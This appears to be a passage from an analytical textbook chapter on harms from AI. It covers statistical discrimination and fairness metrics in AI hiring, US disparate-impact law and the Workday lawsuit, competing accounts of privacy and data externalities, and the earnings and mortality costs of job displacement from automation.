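Statistical discrimination requires no prejudice. In the theory that Edmund Phelps published in 1972, and that Arrow developed at about the same time, employers can't observe how good applicants are, so they use group membership as a clue. Phelps's employer gives every applicant a test, but the test is unreliable. The employer therefore combines the score with the average for the applicant's group:

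prediction = *r* × score + (1 − *r*) × group average

Here *r* is the reliability of the test, from 0 to 1. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and two applicants both score 70. The employer predicts 65 for the applicant whose group averages 60, but 60 for the applicant whose group averages 50. The second applicant may lose the job despite doing equally well on the test.

The second applicant has reason to complain, but the employer's decision is not inefficient in this simple model. As long as the averages are correct, an employer who uses them picks better workers than one who ignores them. Banning the use of averages would move jobs from some people to others without raising output, and might lower it.

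### When accurate predictions waste talent

The simple model assumes that people's skills don't depend on how employers treat them. Arrow dropped that assumption, and Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury worked out the consequences in 1993. Suppose training costs a worker $8,000, and a good job is worth $20,000 more than a bad one. In a group that employers trust, training raises the chance of a good job from 20% to 90%, which is worth $14,000, so people train. Employers expect few skilled applicants from a second group and hold its members to a higher standard. Training raises their chance only from 5% to 30%, and because that is worth $5,000, they don't train. Employers then find few skilled applicants in the second group, as they expected.

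The two groups may have started out equally able. Every prediction is accurate, but the outcome is inefficient because each person in the second group misses a net gain of $6,000 and employers miss out on skilled workers. An AI system trained on data from this labour market would learn the pattern correctly and help to preserve it.

Discrimination is also inefficient when the predictions are wrong, and employers may never find out. An employer sees how the people it hired perform, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. In Becker's theory, a competitor would profit by hiring people who were wrongly rejected. The competitor is less likely to hire them if it uses the same software and rejects the same people.

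### One hiring system, four rates

Suppose 100 people from an ethnic majority and 100 from a minority apply to one employer. Sixty of the majority applicants and 30 of the minority applicants would perform well. An AI system selects 90 people, with these results:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would perform well | 60 | 30 |
| Selected | 60 | 30 |
| Selected and would perform well | 54 | 27 |
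| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 15% | About 4% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 30% |

Precision is the share of selected people who would perform well. The true-positive rate is the share of good applicants whom the system selects, and the false-positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants it selects. The system selects 90% of good applicants from each group. But it also selects 15% of unsuitable applicants from the majority, 3.5 times the rate for unsuitable applicants from the minority.

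The employer can't fix this by adjusting the system, because the four rates depend on each other. If *p* is the share of a group who would perform well, then:

selection rate = *p* × true-positive rate ÷ precision

This holds because there are two ways to count the good applicants whom the system selects. They are 90% of the good applicants, and also 90% of the selected ones. The unsuitable people it selects are the other 10% of those selected. Dividing them by all the unsuitable applicants in the group gives the false-positive rate:

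false-positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × true-positive rate × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision]

For the majority, the false-positive rate is (0.6 ÷ 0.4) × 0.9 × (0.1 ÷ 0.9), or 15%. For the minority, *p* is 0.3 and the rate is 4.3%. If precision and the true-positive rate are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the false-positive and selection rates must generally differ. An exception is a system that selects every good applicant and nobody else, which would have a false-positive rate of zero in both groups, but its selection rates would still be 60% and 30%.

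Alexandra Chouldechova published a version of the second formula in 2017. A year earlier, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar impossibility result for systems that produce scores. These results explain a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer replied that defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both findings can be true, because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups and the software's predictions were far from perfect.

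A false positive in court may deprive a defendant of their freedom, but in hiring it gives an unsuitable applicant a job. Anyone choosing which error rate to equalise therefore has to consider who gains or suffers from each kind of error.

### Three verdicts on the same system

An economist would notice that 81 of the 90 people hired perform well. If the employer had to select 45 from each group, and the system couldn't rank people more finely, only about 68 would perform well. Equal selection might still raise output in the long run if only 30 minority applicants are suitable because the rest expected rejection and didn't train. The economist might also check for prejudice. A prejudiced employer would hold minority applicants to a higher standard, so those it hired would outperform the others. Here 90% of hires in each group perform well, which gives no sign of a higher standard, but equal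 averages can hide unequal treatment of borderline applicants.

Fairness researchers would disagree about this system. It satisfies equality of opportunity, as Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro defined it in 2016, because good applicants from both groups have the same chance of being selected. It fails demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. Someone who thinks employers owe equal treatment only to equally able applicants has reason to prefer equality of opportunity. But that standard accepts the effects of schooling as given, so someone who blames the difference in ability on worse schools has reason to prefer parity. Parity alone is a poor goal, though, because the employer could achieve it by levelling down to only 30 majority applicants. Both groups of researchers should also ask who decided what "performing well" meant, because if biased managers supplied the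 ratings, the true-positive rates are wrong too.

An American lawyer would start by dividing 30% by 60%, which gives 0.5. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The employer would need to select 48 minority applicants to reach four-fifths. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and failing it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law.

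### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, supports two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment, which the law firm Ogletree Deakins describes as intentional, occurs when an employer treats someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than others, and a plaintiff needn't prove intent.

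If the employer in the example used ethnicity to predict performance, as Phelps's employer does, that would be disparate treatment even if the predictions were accurate. The law therefore prohibits some discrimination that an economist would call efficient. This fits the rights-based conception, which holds that each applicant has a right not to have their ethnicity counted against them.

The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high-school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Congress later wrote disparate impact into Title VII, and a claim now has three steps:

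1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The ratio of 0.5 would help a plaintiff with the first step, but the employer could point to its system's 90% precision at the second. The plaintiff would then have to find another system that picks equally good workers with a smaller gap.

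It is debatable whether disparate impact violates anyone's rights or is an unfair distribution that the law happens to regulate. In *Griggs*, the court said that Congress cared about the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, treats disparate impact as a way to uncover hidden intent to discriminate. On that reading, unequal results matter only as evidence of unequal treatment, which is the only wrong.

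### US policy since April 2025

The opinion is part of a wider change. In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close every disparate-impact investigation.

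Leah Cross, a former Amazon driver, complained that delivery quotas left no time for bathroom breaks and so affected women more. She sued the EEOC, but a judge ruled that she lacked standing and could sue Amazon instead. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise employers to keep auditing their hiring because private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims.

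The June 2026 opinion would make such claims much harder to win. It presumes that selection procedures are job-related and would treat only irrational or arbitrary ones as unlawful. According to the Justice Department, employers could use aptitude tests and criminal-background checks without fearing liability merely because groups get different results. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the older approach pushes employers to select by race, as the employer in the example would if it raised minority selections from 30 to 48 just to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

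An employer can narrow a racial gap by dropping a requirement that doesn't predict performance, such as the diploma in *Griggs*. But the Office of Legal Counsel counts even a race-neutral change as discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance, which leaves employers few safe ways to respond to a gap they discover. Former leaders of federal equal-employment agencies have disputed its opinion. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they say that the Supreme Court has enforced both parts of Title VII for years without finding a conflict, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence no other justice joined.

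Other agencies have moved in the same direction. In July 2026, the Education Department stopped treating unintentional disparities in schools as discrimination, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports a similar decision by the Federal Trade Commission. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines, with a projected effective date of January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

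Disparities may also become harder to see. Large companies have had to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers since 1966. The EEOC voted 2–1 in December 2026 to end that requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

### Mobley v. Workday

The main American test of AI hiring is a private lawsuit that Derek Mobley filed against Workday in 2023. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and that every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the judge rejected claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed.

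Workday sells software and doesn't employ the people it screens, so the plaintiffs also had to show that it could have a legal duty to them. The judge, Rita Lin, accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent because, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, customers had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In March 2026 Lin ruled that applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law, as HR Dive (2026) reported. In June she let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its headquarters there.

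More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, which Lin provisionally allowed as a collective action in May 2025. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to certify nationwide classes. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group too, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says its customers make the decisions and there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak evidence, because the people who join such a lawsuit are mostly rejected applicants. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

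To make a table like the one above, the plaintiffs would need selection rates for each group. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias tests secret, because its lawyers had curated the data to give legal advice. She also ruled that Workday didn't have to produce its customers' applicant data, which it doesn't control. A company can therefore find a large gap when it tests its software and keep the result from the people affected.

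### Testing with random names

Researchers without access to a company's records can audit it by sending matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent identity. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An, Difang Huang, Chen Lin and Mingzhu Tai used this method to test five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models scored about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. The researchers assigned race and gender at random, so any systematic difference in scores came from the models' response to identity.

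The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores than comparable white men. An and colleagues estimate that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. Whether a three-point gap passes the four-fifths rule depends on how selective the employer is. If an employer hired 50% of the favoured group and 47% of the other, the ratio would be 0.94, which passes. If it hired 10% and 7%, the ratio would be 0.7, which fails.

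Under the rights-based conception, the ratio hardly matters, because the applicant's apparent race made the same résumé do worse. An economist couldn't tell from the audit alone whether the models were using race as a clue to real differences or repeating a prejudice in their training data. Companies have since replaced all five models, so the figures may not apply to current ones. An earlier audit also found a different pattern for gender. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested models that match résumés to job descriptions and found that they significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons but women's names in only 11%.

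### Sensitive data in the European Union

European employers that want to check their own systems need to know applicants' ethnicity or health to compare selection rates, but the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The AI Act originally made an exception only for developers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 extends the exception to bias detection and correction in other AI systems and models, according to Orrick.

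An organisation can use the exception only where strictly necessary. It must first consider whether synthetic or less sensitive data would be enough. If neither would work, it must replace names with codes, limit who can see and share the records, and delete them promptly. In the example, the employer could use applicants' ethnicity to discover that the selection rates were 60% and 30%, but could not keep it on file for later hiring decisions. The amendment doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias, so the employer need not calculate these rates.

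## Is a loss of privacy an insult to dignity or an economic cost?

In case B, a company profiles 50 million people without their consent, and nothing else happens to them. Suppose most of them never find out. Some lawyers and philosophers think the company has still wronged all 50 million, because they see secret profiling as an insult to dignity. Many economists would first ask how the company uses the profiles, since sharing personal facts can make people better off as well as worse off.

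### Privacy as dignity

The American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published *The Right to Privacy* in 1890, when "instantaneous photographs" and gossip columns were new worries. They argued that judges already protected a general right "to be let alone", though the judges usually called it property. In one example, a man's diary records that he and his wife ate dinner apart one evening. The law would stop anyone from publishing that fact, even someone who had obtained the diary lawfully. Property rights don't easily explain this, because the man wants peace of mind, not the profits from publication. Warren and Brandeis concluded that the law was protecting his "inviolate personality", much as it protects people from assault.

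They still described the injury largely as mental suffering, but people who never hear about a profile don't suffer mentally from it. In 1960 the legal scholar William Prosser went further and reduced privacy to interests in reputation, emotional peace and intangible property. Edward Bloustein replied in 1964 with an essay later reprinted as *Privacy as an aspect of human dignity* (1984). According to *Internet, Privacy, and Progressive Halakhah*, Prosser was puzzled that courts compensated people for intrusions that had caused no serious mental harm. Bloustein thought dignity explained these awards. In his view, a landlord who hides a camera in a tenant's bedroom wrongs the tenant even if the tenant never finds out.

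West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court turned this idea into a constitutional right in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*. The case concerned a compulsory census with questions about people's homes, jobs and journeys to work. The judges derived a right to "informational self-determination" from human dignity and the free development of personality. This right lets individuals decide, in principle, who may have their data and for what purpose. The judges reasoned that people who can't tell who knows what about them may stay away from a demonstration or a citizens' group, which damages democracy as well as the individual. They also held that no data can be assumed insignificant any more, because computers can link harmless facts into a profile.

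A clear and proportionate law may restrict the right for an overriding public interest. The court upheld most of the census but struck down rules that let officials correct local registers with census answers and pass individual answers to other authorities.

The court's point about demonstrations applies only if people suspect that someone is watching, so it gives no reason to object to a profile so secret that nobody changes their behaviour. The argument from dignity still applies, because the company in case B made a decision that belonged to the people it profiled. Under the rights-based conception, it wronged them much as a trespasser wrongs a landowner even without damaging the land. Sending them useful discounts wouldn't make up for that wrong, but asking for their consent beforehand might have prevented it.

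### Privacy as an economic good

In a 1978 article, the legal scholar Richard Posner treated privacy and prying as two economic goods. One person will spend something to hide a fact, and another will spend something to discover it. Whether the law should help the person hiding it depends on the fact. Notes on Posner from Pomona College give the example of what someone looks like in the shower, which can stay private without making anyone else worse off. But a job applicant who hides a criminal record may be hired by an employer that would otherwise have refused. Posner called such concealment "a species of fraud" (quoted in Econlib, 2005) and thought the law should not help people hide their medical history from insurers.

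Insurance is a harder case than Posner's phrase suggests. Suppose 1,000 people each earn $50,000, and 100 of them will develop an illness that costs $20,000 to treat. If nobody can tell who they are, an insurer can cover its costs by charging everyone $2,000. If the insurer can tell, it charges those 100 people $20,000 each and the others nothing. The total cost of treatment is the same, so in dollars the information only changes who pays. But on the logarithmic income scale, the 100 together lose about 47 units of wellbeing and the other 900 together gain about 37, so total wellbeing falls.

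Posner could reply that people who know they are ill will buy the $2,000 policy, while healthy people will find it a bad deal and drop out. The insurer would then have to raise the price for everyone who stayed. That is a real problem for voluntary insurance, though a government can avoid it by making insurance compulsory. In their 2016 survey of the economics of privacy, Alessandro Acquisti, Curtis Taylor and Liad Wagman found that protecting privacy raises welfare in some situations and lowers it in others.

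*Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022) describes a real version of case B, which an Illinois court heard in 1995. American Express had sorted its cardholders by their spending habits and used the profiles for marketing. The court ruled against the cardholders, reasoning that the lists were valuable because the company had categorised and combined the names, and that it had not deprived any cardholder of whatever value their own name had.

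### When one person's data reveals another's

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows why the value of a single person's data can be misleading. Its model begins with two people whose data are closely related, such as identical twins, where one twin's DNA reveals nearly everything about the other's.

Suppose a company would gain $10 from knowing the genetic makeup of each of two identical twins. The first twin values her privacy at $5, and the second values hers at $40. The company can offer the first twin more than $5, so she is willing to sell. The company then knows almost everything about the second twin too. Refusing to sell would no longer protect her, so she might as well accept a few cents. But once the second twin sells, the first has nothing left to protect either, and her price also falls to a few cents.

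Both twins have consented, and the company has paid them almost nothing. It gains $20, while they lose privacy worth $45 to them. Acemoglu and colleagues express the total as:

social surplus = sum over all users of (1 − *v*) × leaked information

Here *v* is the value of a user's privacy relative to the information's value to the company. Leaked information is how much the data reduce the company's error in estimating what the user is like. For the twins, *v* is 0.5 and 4, so the surplus is (0.5 × $10) − (3 × $10), a loss of $25.

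Economists call such an effect on a third party an externality. In this model, when people give their data away for little or nothing, the low price shows only that other people have already given the information away, though many have taken it as evidence that people don't care much about privacy. An analyst who relied on individual consent would record two voluntary sales and miss a net loss of $25.

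Competition between companies doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. A tax tailored to each person's effect on others would solve it, but no government could calculate such a tax. Acemoglu and colleagues propose an intermediary that removes whatever a person's data would reveal about others before passing the data on. Identical twins would then have almost nothing to sell. The model doesn't show how large these losses are in practice, because that depends on how closely people's data are related and how differently they value privacy.

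### Adam's tattoo and Ben's arrest

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen describes Adam, a former gang member who regrets his past. He posts photos of his tattoos on a website and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. A company uses the photos to train recognition software, and police use the software to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo.

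Adam shared his data willingly and approves of how the police use it, so giving him more control over it wouldn't help Ben. Viljoen calls the link between Adam and the company a vertical relation and the link between Adam and Ben a horizontal one. Privacy law deals mainly with vertical relations. But companies collect data largely because what they learn about some people lets them predict or influence others who share a feature with those people.

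Viljoen agrees with Acemoglu and colleagues that data sales affect outsiders, but rejects the comparison with pollution because a data company makes its money from the horizontal relations, while a factory owner would gladly get rid of the smoke. Acemoglu and colleagues would weigh Ben's loss against the value of the software to others. Viljoen instead objects to data relations that create or deepen social inequality, which brings her close to the distributive conception. She wants democratic institutions to decide which data uses to allow, but a majority might vote for tattoo recognition because it doesn't share Ben's tattoo, so he would still need some rights that a vote can't remove.

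### Five dollars or eighty?

Case B values each person's loss at the $5 they would have paid to avoid it. In *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, Winegar and Sunstein (2019) surveyed 2,416 Americans and found that the median person would pay $5 a month to keep their data private, but would demand $80 a month to allow access to it. Economists call the first amount willingness to pay and the second willingness to accept. The second is often about twice the first, but here it was 16 times as large.

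People are more willing to forgo money to keep privacy than to gain it. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, gave shoppers either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that would link their purchases to their names, and let them swap cards. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only about a tenth of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity.

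At $80 a person, the loss in case B rises from $250 million to $4 billion, 40 times a year's losses from discrimination in case A. On the logarithmic income scale, it rises from 5,000 units to about 80,000, more than the net loss of 18,700 from automation in case C. The expected loss from extinction risk, $1 trillion, is still much larger.

The $80 figure is the better measure. Willingness to pay is the right measure if the company is entitled to profile people and they have to pay it to stop. If people are entitled to withhold their data, the company should have had to buy their permission, and the loss should be measured by the price they would have accepted. Willingness to pay also depends on what people can afford. Someone with $20 left at the end of the month can't offer $80, however much they dislike being profiled. An economist therefore has to decide who holds the right before calculating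 the loss, so the economic account can't replace the rights-based one here.

Even so, $4 billion is a poor estimate. Winegar and Sunstein think both measures are highly unreliable because people lack information and have behavioural biases. They think policymakers should give the measures little or no weight unless someone corrects for these problems. The second twin's few cents would be an even worse guide, because she named her price after her sister had sold.

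Economists can count something like an interest in dignity as a cost. *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (Lin, 2020) separates people's taste for privacy for its own sake from their fear of losing money through disclosure. The taste was worth between $0 and $5 for each demographic fact and varied widely between people. This variation matters in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, where people who hardly mind sharing their data can reveal information about people who do mind.

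### Seven types of privacy harm

Citron and Solove sort privacy harms into seven types. Only one of them clearly occurs in case B.

| Type | Example | Does it occur in case B? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | A data broker sells a woman's work address to a man who then kills her | No |
| Economic | A thief borrows money in someone else's name | Only if someone misuses the profiles |
| Reputational | A networking site pesters people's contacts in their name | Only if others see the profiles |
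| Psychological | Fear, embarrassment or constant unwanted calls | Only if people find out |
| Autonomy | Manipulation, broken promises or loss of control over data | Yes |
| Discrimination | An employer uses a profile to exclude an ethnic group | Only if someone uses the profiles this way |
| Relationship | A leaked confidence destroys trust between friends | Only if the profiles leak |

Citron and Solove define harms as things that leave people or society worse off. Whether the loss of control in case B meets that definition depends on whether control is part of a good life or only a means to one. If it is only a means, people who never notice the loss and never suffer from it are no worse off, and it would be clearer to say that the company wronged them. Citron and Solove also argue that courts often shouldn't require harm, for example when a lawsuit is meant to deter companies from breaking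 the law.

The typology is based on American case law, which may not reflect what bothers people most. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) points to empirical research in which people's experiences of privacy harms differed greatly from the descriptions in legal frameworks.

### Inference, memory and chatbots

AI has made it cheap to infer sensitive facts from harmless ones. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues asked language models to guess personal details, such as location and income, from people's Reddit comments. The best model guessed correctly up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. American judges have been slow to recognise how much small facts reveal. In 2016 the Supreme Court gave an incorrect zip code as an example of an error that could hardly hurt anyone. Citron and Solove reply that a zip code can suggest a person's race, religion and income.

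In *Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026), Grant argues that privacy law focuses on the moment when information is disclosed, while most inferences never leave the system that made them. These inferences still affect what people see and sometimes which opportunities they get. Grant finds a partial exception in biometric cases, where courts have treated creating a faceprint as significant even if nobody uses it further.

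On the economic account, an inference is good or bad depending on how it is used. A company that correctly infers that someone is ill might prompt them to see a doctor, or might raise their insurance premium. On the dignity account, the inference itself is objectionable, but defenders of this view have to explain why ordinary guesses are acceptable. A doctor who notices a stranger's tremor on a bus and suspects Parkinson's disease wrongs nobody. The German judgment suggests an answer, because the court objected to storing facts indefinitely and linking them in ways the person can't control, which the doctor doesn't do.

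Models can also memorise their training data. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, had memorised a few books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel, but had not memorised most books. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times, so they are less likely to memorise a private person's phone number from a single web page than a famous novel.

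Suppose a model has memorised the numbers of a million people. If each faces a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone extracts their number and causes a $500 loss, the total expected loss is $5,000. A cost-benefit analyst would not spend millions of dollars retraining the model to prevent that. Someone who holds the dignity account would say people should be able to have their details removed, and the German court lists deletion among the essential safeguards. Deletion is much easier in a database than in a trained model, whose "memory" resists erasure, according to Kamp in *From property to power*.

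Conversations with chatbots can reveal more than a company could infer from shopping habits. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. The requirement to preserve new conversations ended that September. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise advertisements. It promised not to use topics such as health and religion in this way, but that protects people only if Meta doesn't infer the same facts from other topics.

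Here the two accounts mostly agree. Users who expected to be able to delete a conversation have lost control over it, which is an autonomy harm in Citron and Solove's typology. Confidentiality also has an economic justification (see the notes on Posner), because people speak less candidly without it. Someone who fears that others will read the conversation may not ask about a lump or a debt until it is too late to do much about it.

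Consent can't fully solve the problem, because people also tell chatbots about each other. A woman who asks how to cope with her husband's drinking can agree to let the company keep the conversation, but her husband hasn't agreed, and he can't take back what she has revealed.

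## Is losing a job to AI a harm if society gains?

In case C, automation halves the income of 200,000 workers but leaves the country as a whole $2 billion a year better off. Economists often treat such losses as a transition cost, assuming that most people soon find other work at similar pay, but research on earlier layoffs suggests that long-serving workers often don't.

### What earlier layoffs did to people

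The best-known evidence comes from Pennsylvania in the 1980s. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) compared 9,568 people who left their employers between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed. Everyone in both groups had been with their employer since at least 1974. The paper estimated what each departing worker would have earned by staying, allowing for the worker's usual pay, how fast it had been growing and general pay trends. The loss is the gap between this estimate and actual earnings, the same comparison used in the standard definition of harm.

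Workers who left firms in trouble lost an average of 25% of their yearly earnings in the long term. Their earnings started to fall before they left, and even those who found jobs in similar firms lost a lot. The study behind these findings included only people who earned something in every calendar year, so it leaves out anyone who gave up work for good.

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used American Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to study men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after at least three years with a larger employer. Over the next 20 years, they lost an average of 1.4 years' pay if unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years' pay if it was above 8%, with later losses discounted by 5% a year. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) found that in Washington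 State after the 2008 financial crisis, the losses came mainly from lower hourly wages rather than shorter hours.

Losing a job can also shorten a person's life. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched Pennsylvania employment records to death records. Among men with high seniority, the death rate was 50–100% higher than expected in the year after a layoff and still 10–15% higher 20 years later. An earlier version, *Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes* (2006), calculated that a worker laid off at 40 would lose about a year and a half of life if the effect never wore off. *In Sickness and in Health* (Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, 2020) found that a man's layoff raised his wife's or girlfriend's risk of death as well as his own.

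None of these layoffs involved today's AI, and the studies deliberately focus on the people likely to lose most. American employers laid off about 9 million people a quarter in 2011, and Davis and von Wachter think that many of these losses, perhaps most, caused little hardship. A programmer replaced by AI might find new work more easily than a Pittsburgh steelworker did in 1982, or less easily if AI is spreading through all the jobs the programmer could move to.

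### Has AI already reduced employment?

Studies published in 2025 disagree about how AI has affected workers so far. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. The Budget Lab at Yale compared the mix of occupations in the United States before and after ChatGPT's release and found no clear disruption.

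These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a sharp fall among young people in a few occupations would hardly show in an average across the whole workforce. Technology companies also cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of AI. All three studies describe the effects of AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026.

More recent evidence includes companies' own announcements. Information Age's *Worker on $155k wins unfair dismissal over AI* (2026) reports that the airline Qantas plans to lay off 850 people as part of a partnership that will increase its use of AI, and that the bank NAB has cut 2,500 staff amid "rapid technological change". Such announcements are a poor measure of AI's effect because a company that is losing money may prefer to tell investors that it is modernising.

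Workers' share of American income has also fallen. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, it averaged about 64% of nonfarm business output in the second half of the twentieth century and was below 54% in late 2025. AI can't explain most of that decline, much of which happened between 2000 and 2012. A smaller share doesn't have to mean lower pay. If output doubled while labour's share fell from 60% to 50%, total pay would rise by two-thirds, though company owners would gain much more.

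### Setting the loss against the gain

On the aggregate-welfare conception, it matters how long the losses last. In case C, the winners gain $6 billion a year and the workers lose $4 billion. If both continue for 20 years, the country's net gain is $40 billion before discounting. If the workers return to their old pay after five years but the winners' gains last all 20, the net gain is $100 billion.

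The size of the gain is just as uncertain. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity over ten years with a simple formula:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks affected, 4.6%, by the saving on each, 14.4%, and gets a gain of only 0.66%. He based these inputs on what AI could do at the time, so they are probably too low now. But by the same formula, automation could replace many workers and add little to output if the machines are only slightly cheaper than the people.

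Suppose a company replaces a worker who costs $40,000 a year with an AI system that costs $35,000. If the worker's next job pays $20,000, the company gains $5,000 and the worker loses $20,000, so together they are $15,000 worse off. The company automates anyway because it doesn't bear the worker's loss. If the next job pays $38,000, the same decision leaves them $3,000 better off. So even someone who cares only about total welfare needs to know what happens to people after a layoff. The 25% loss in Pennsylvania is a reason to doubt that every profitable replacement benefits society.

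The usual sum for case C also leaves out deaths. If a life is worth $10 million and a 40-year-old has 40 years left, each year of life is worth $250,000. Losing a year and a half would cost each worker $375,000. For all 200,000 workers, that is $75 billion, or more than 37 years of the country's net gain. The true figure would probably be lower, because few groups of workers would closely resemble long-serving men in 1980s Pennsylvania. But even a tenth of that loss would equal nearly four years of the net gain.

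### Does anyone compensate the losers?

The winners in case C could compensate the workers in full and still come out ahead, which is all the Kaldor-Hicks test requires. On the distributive conception, whether the job loss is a harm depends on whether the winners actually compensate them.

When Chinese imports grew rapidly after 1990, American workers received very little compensation. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2013 that in the areas most exposed to the imports, household earnings fell by about $550 a year per working-age adult for every $1,000 of extra imports per worker, while government payments rose by only about $58 a person. At that rate, a worker in case C who lost $20,000 would get back about $2,000.

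The United States had a scheme for this purpose. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962, paid for retraining and gave longer income support to people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. An official evaluation in 2012 found that participants were earning less after four years than similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits, but the participants may have had worse prospects from the start. Benjamin Hyman (2018) avoided this problem by comparing workers whose applications happened to go to lenient or strict officials. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that time. The government stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, when the programme's authorisation lapsed.

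The same programme offered wage insurance to some workers over 50. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that the insurance got people back to work sooner and roughly paid for itself. It would help in case C, but a worker whose pay fell from $40,000 to $20,000 would use up the whole $10,000 in the first year.

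A scheme for AI would be harder to run than one for trade. Officials can check whether steel imports have risen, but they would struggle to tell whether a company dismissed someone because of AI, a recession or bad management. General wage insurance would avoid this problem by paying people whatever the cause. But it would also cover people whom few would call badly off, such as a lawyer whose salary falls from $200,000 to $120,000, so a prioritarian would want an income limit.

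### What the right to work guarantees

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, recognises everyone's right to the opportunity to earn a living by work they freely choose or accept. The committee that monitors the treaty (CESCR) interprets this right in *General comment No. 18* (2005), which calls the right to work "an inseparable and inherent part of human dignity". But it is not "an absolute and unconditional right to obtain employment", the comment explains, so nobody can use it to demand a particular job.

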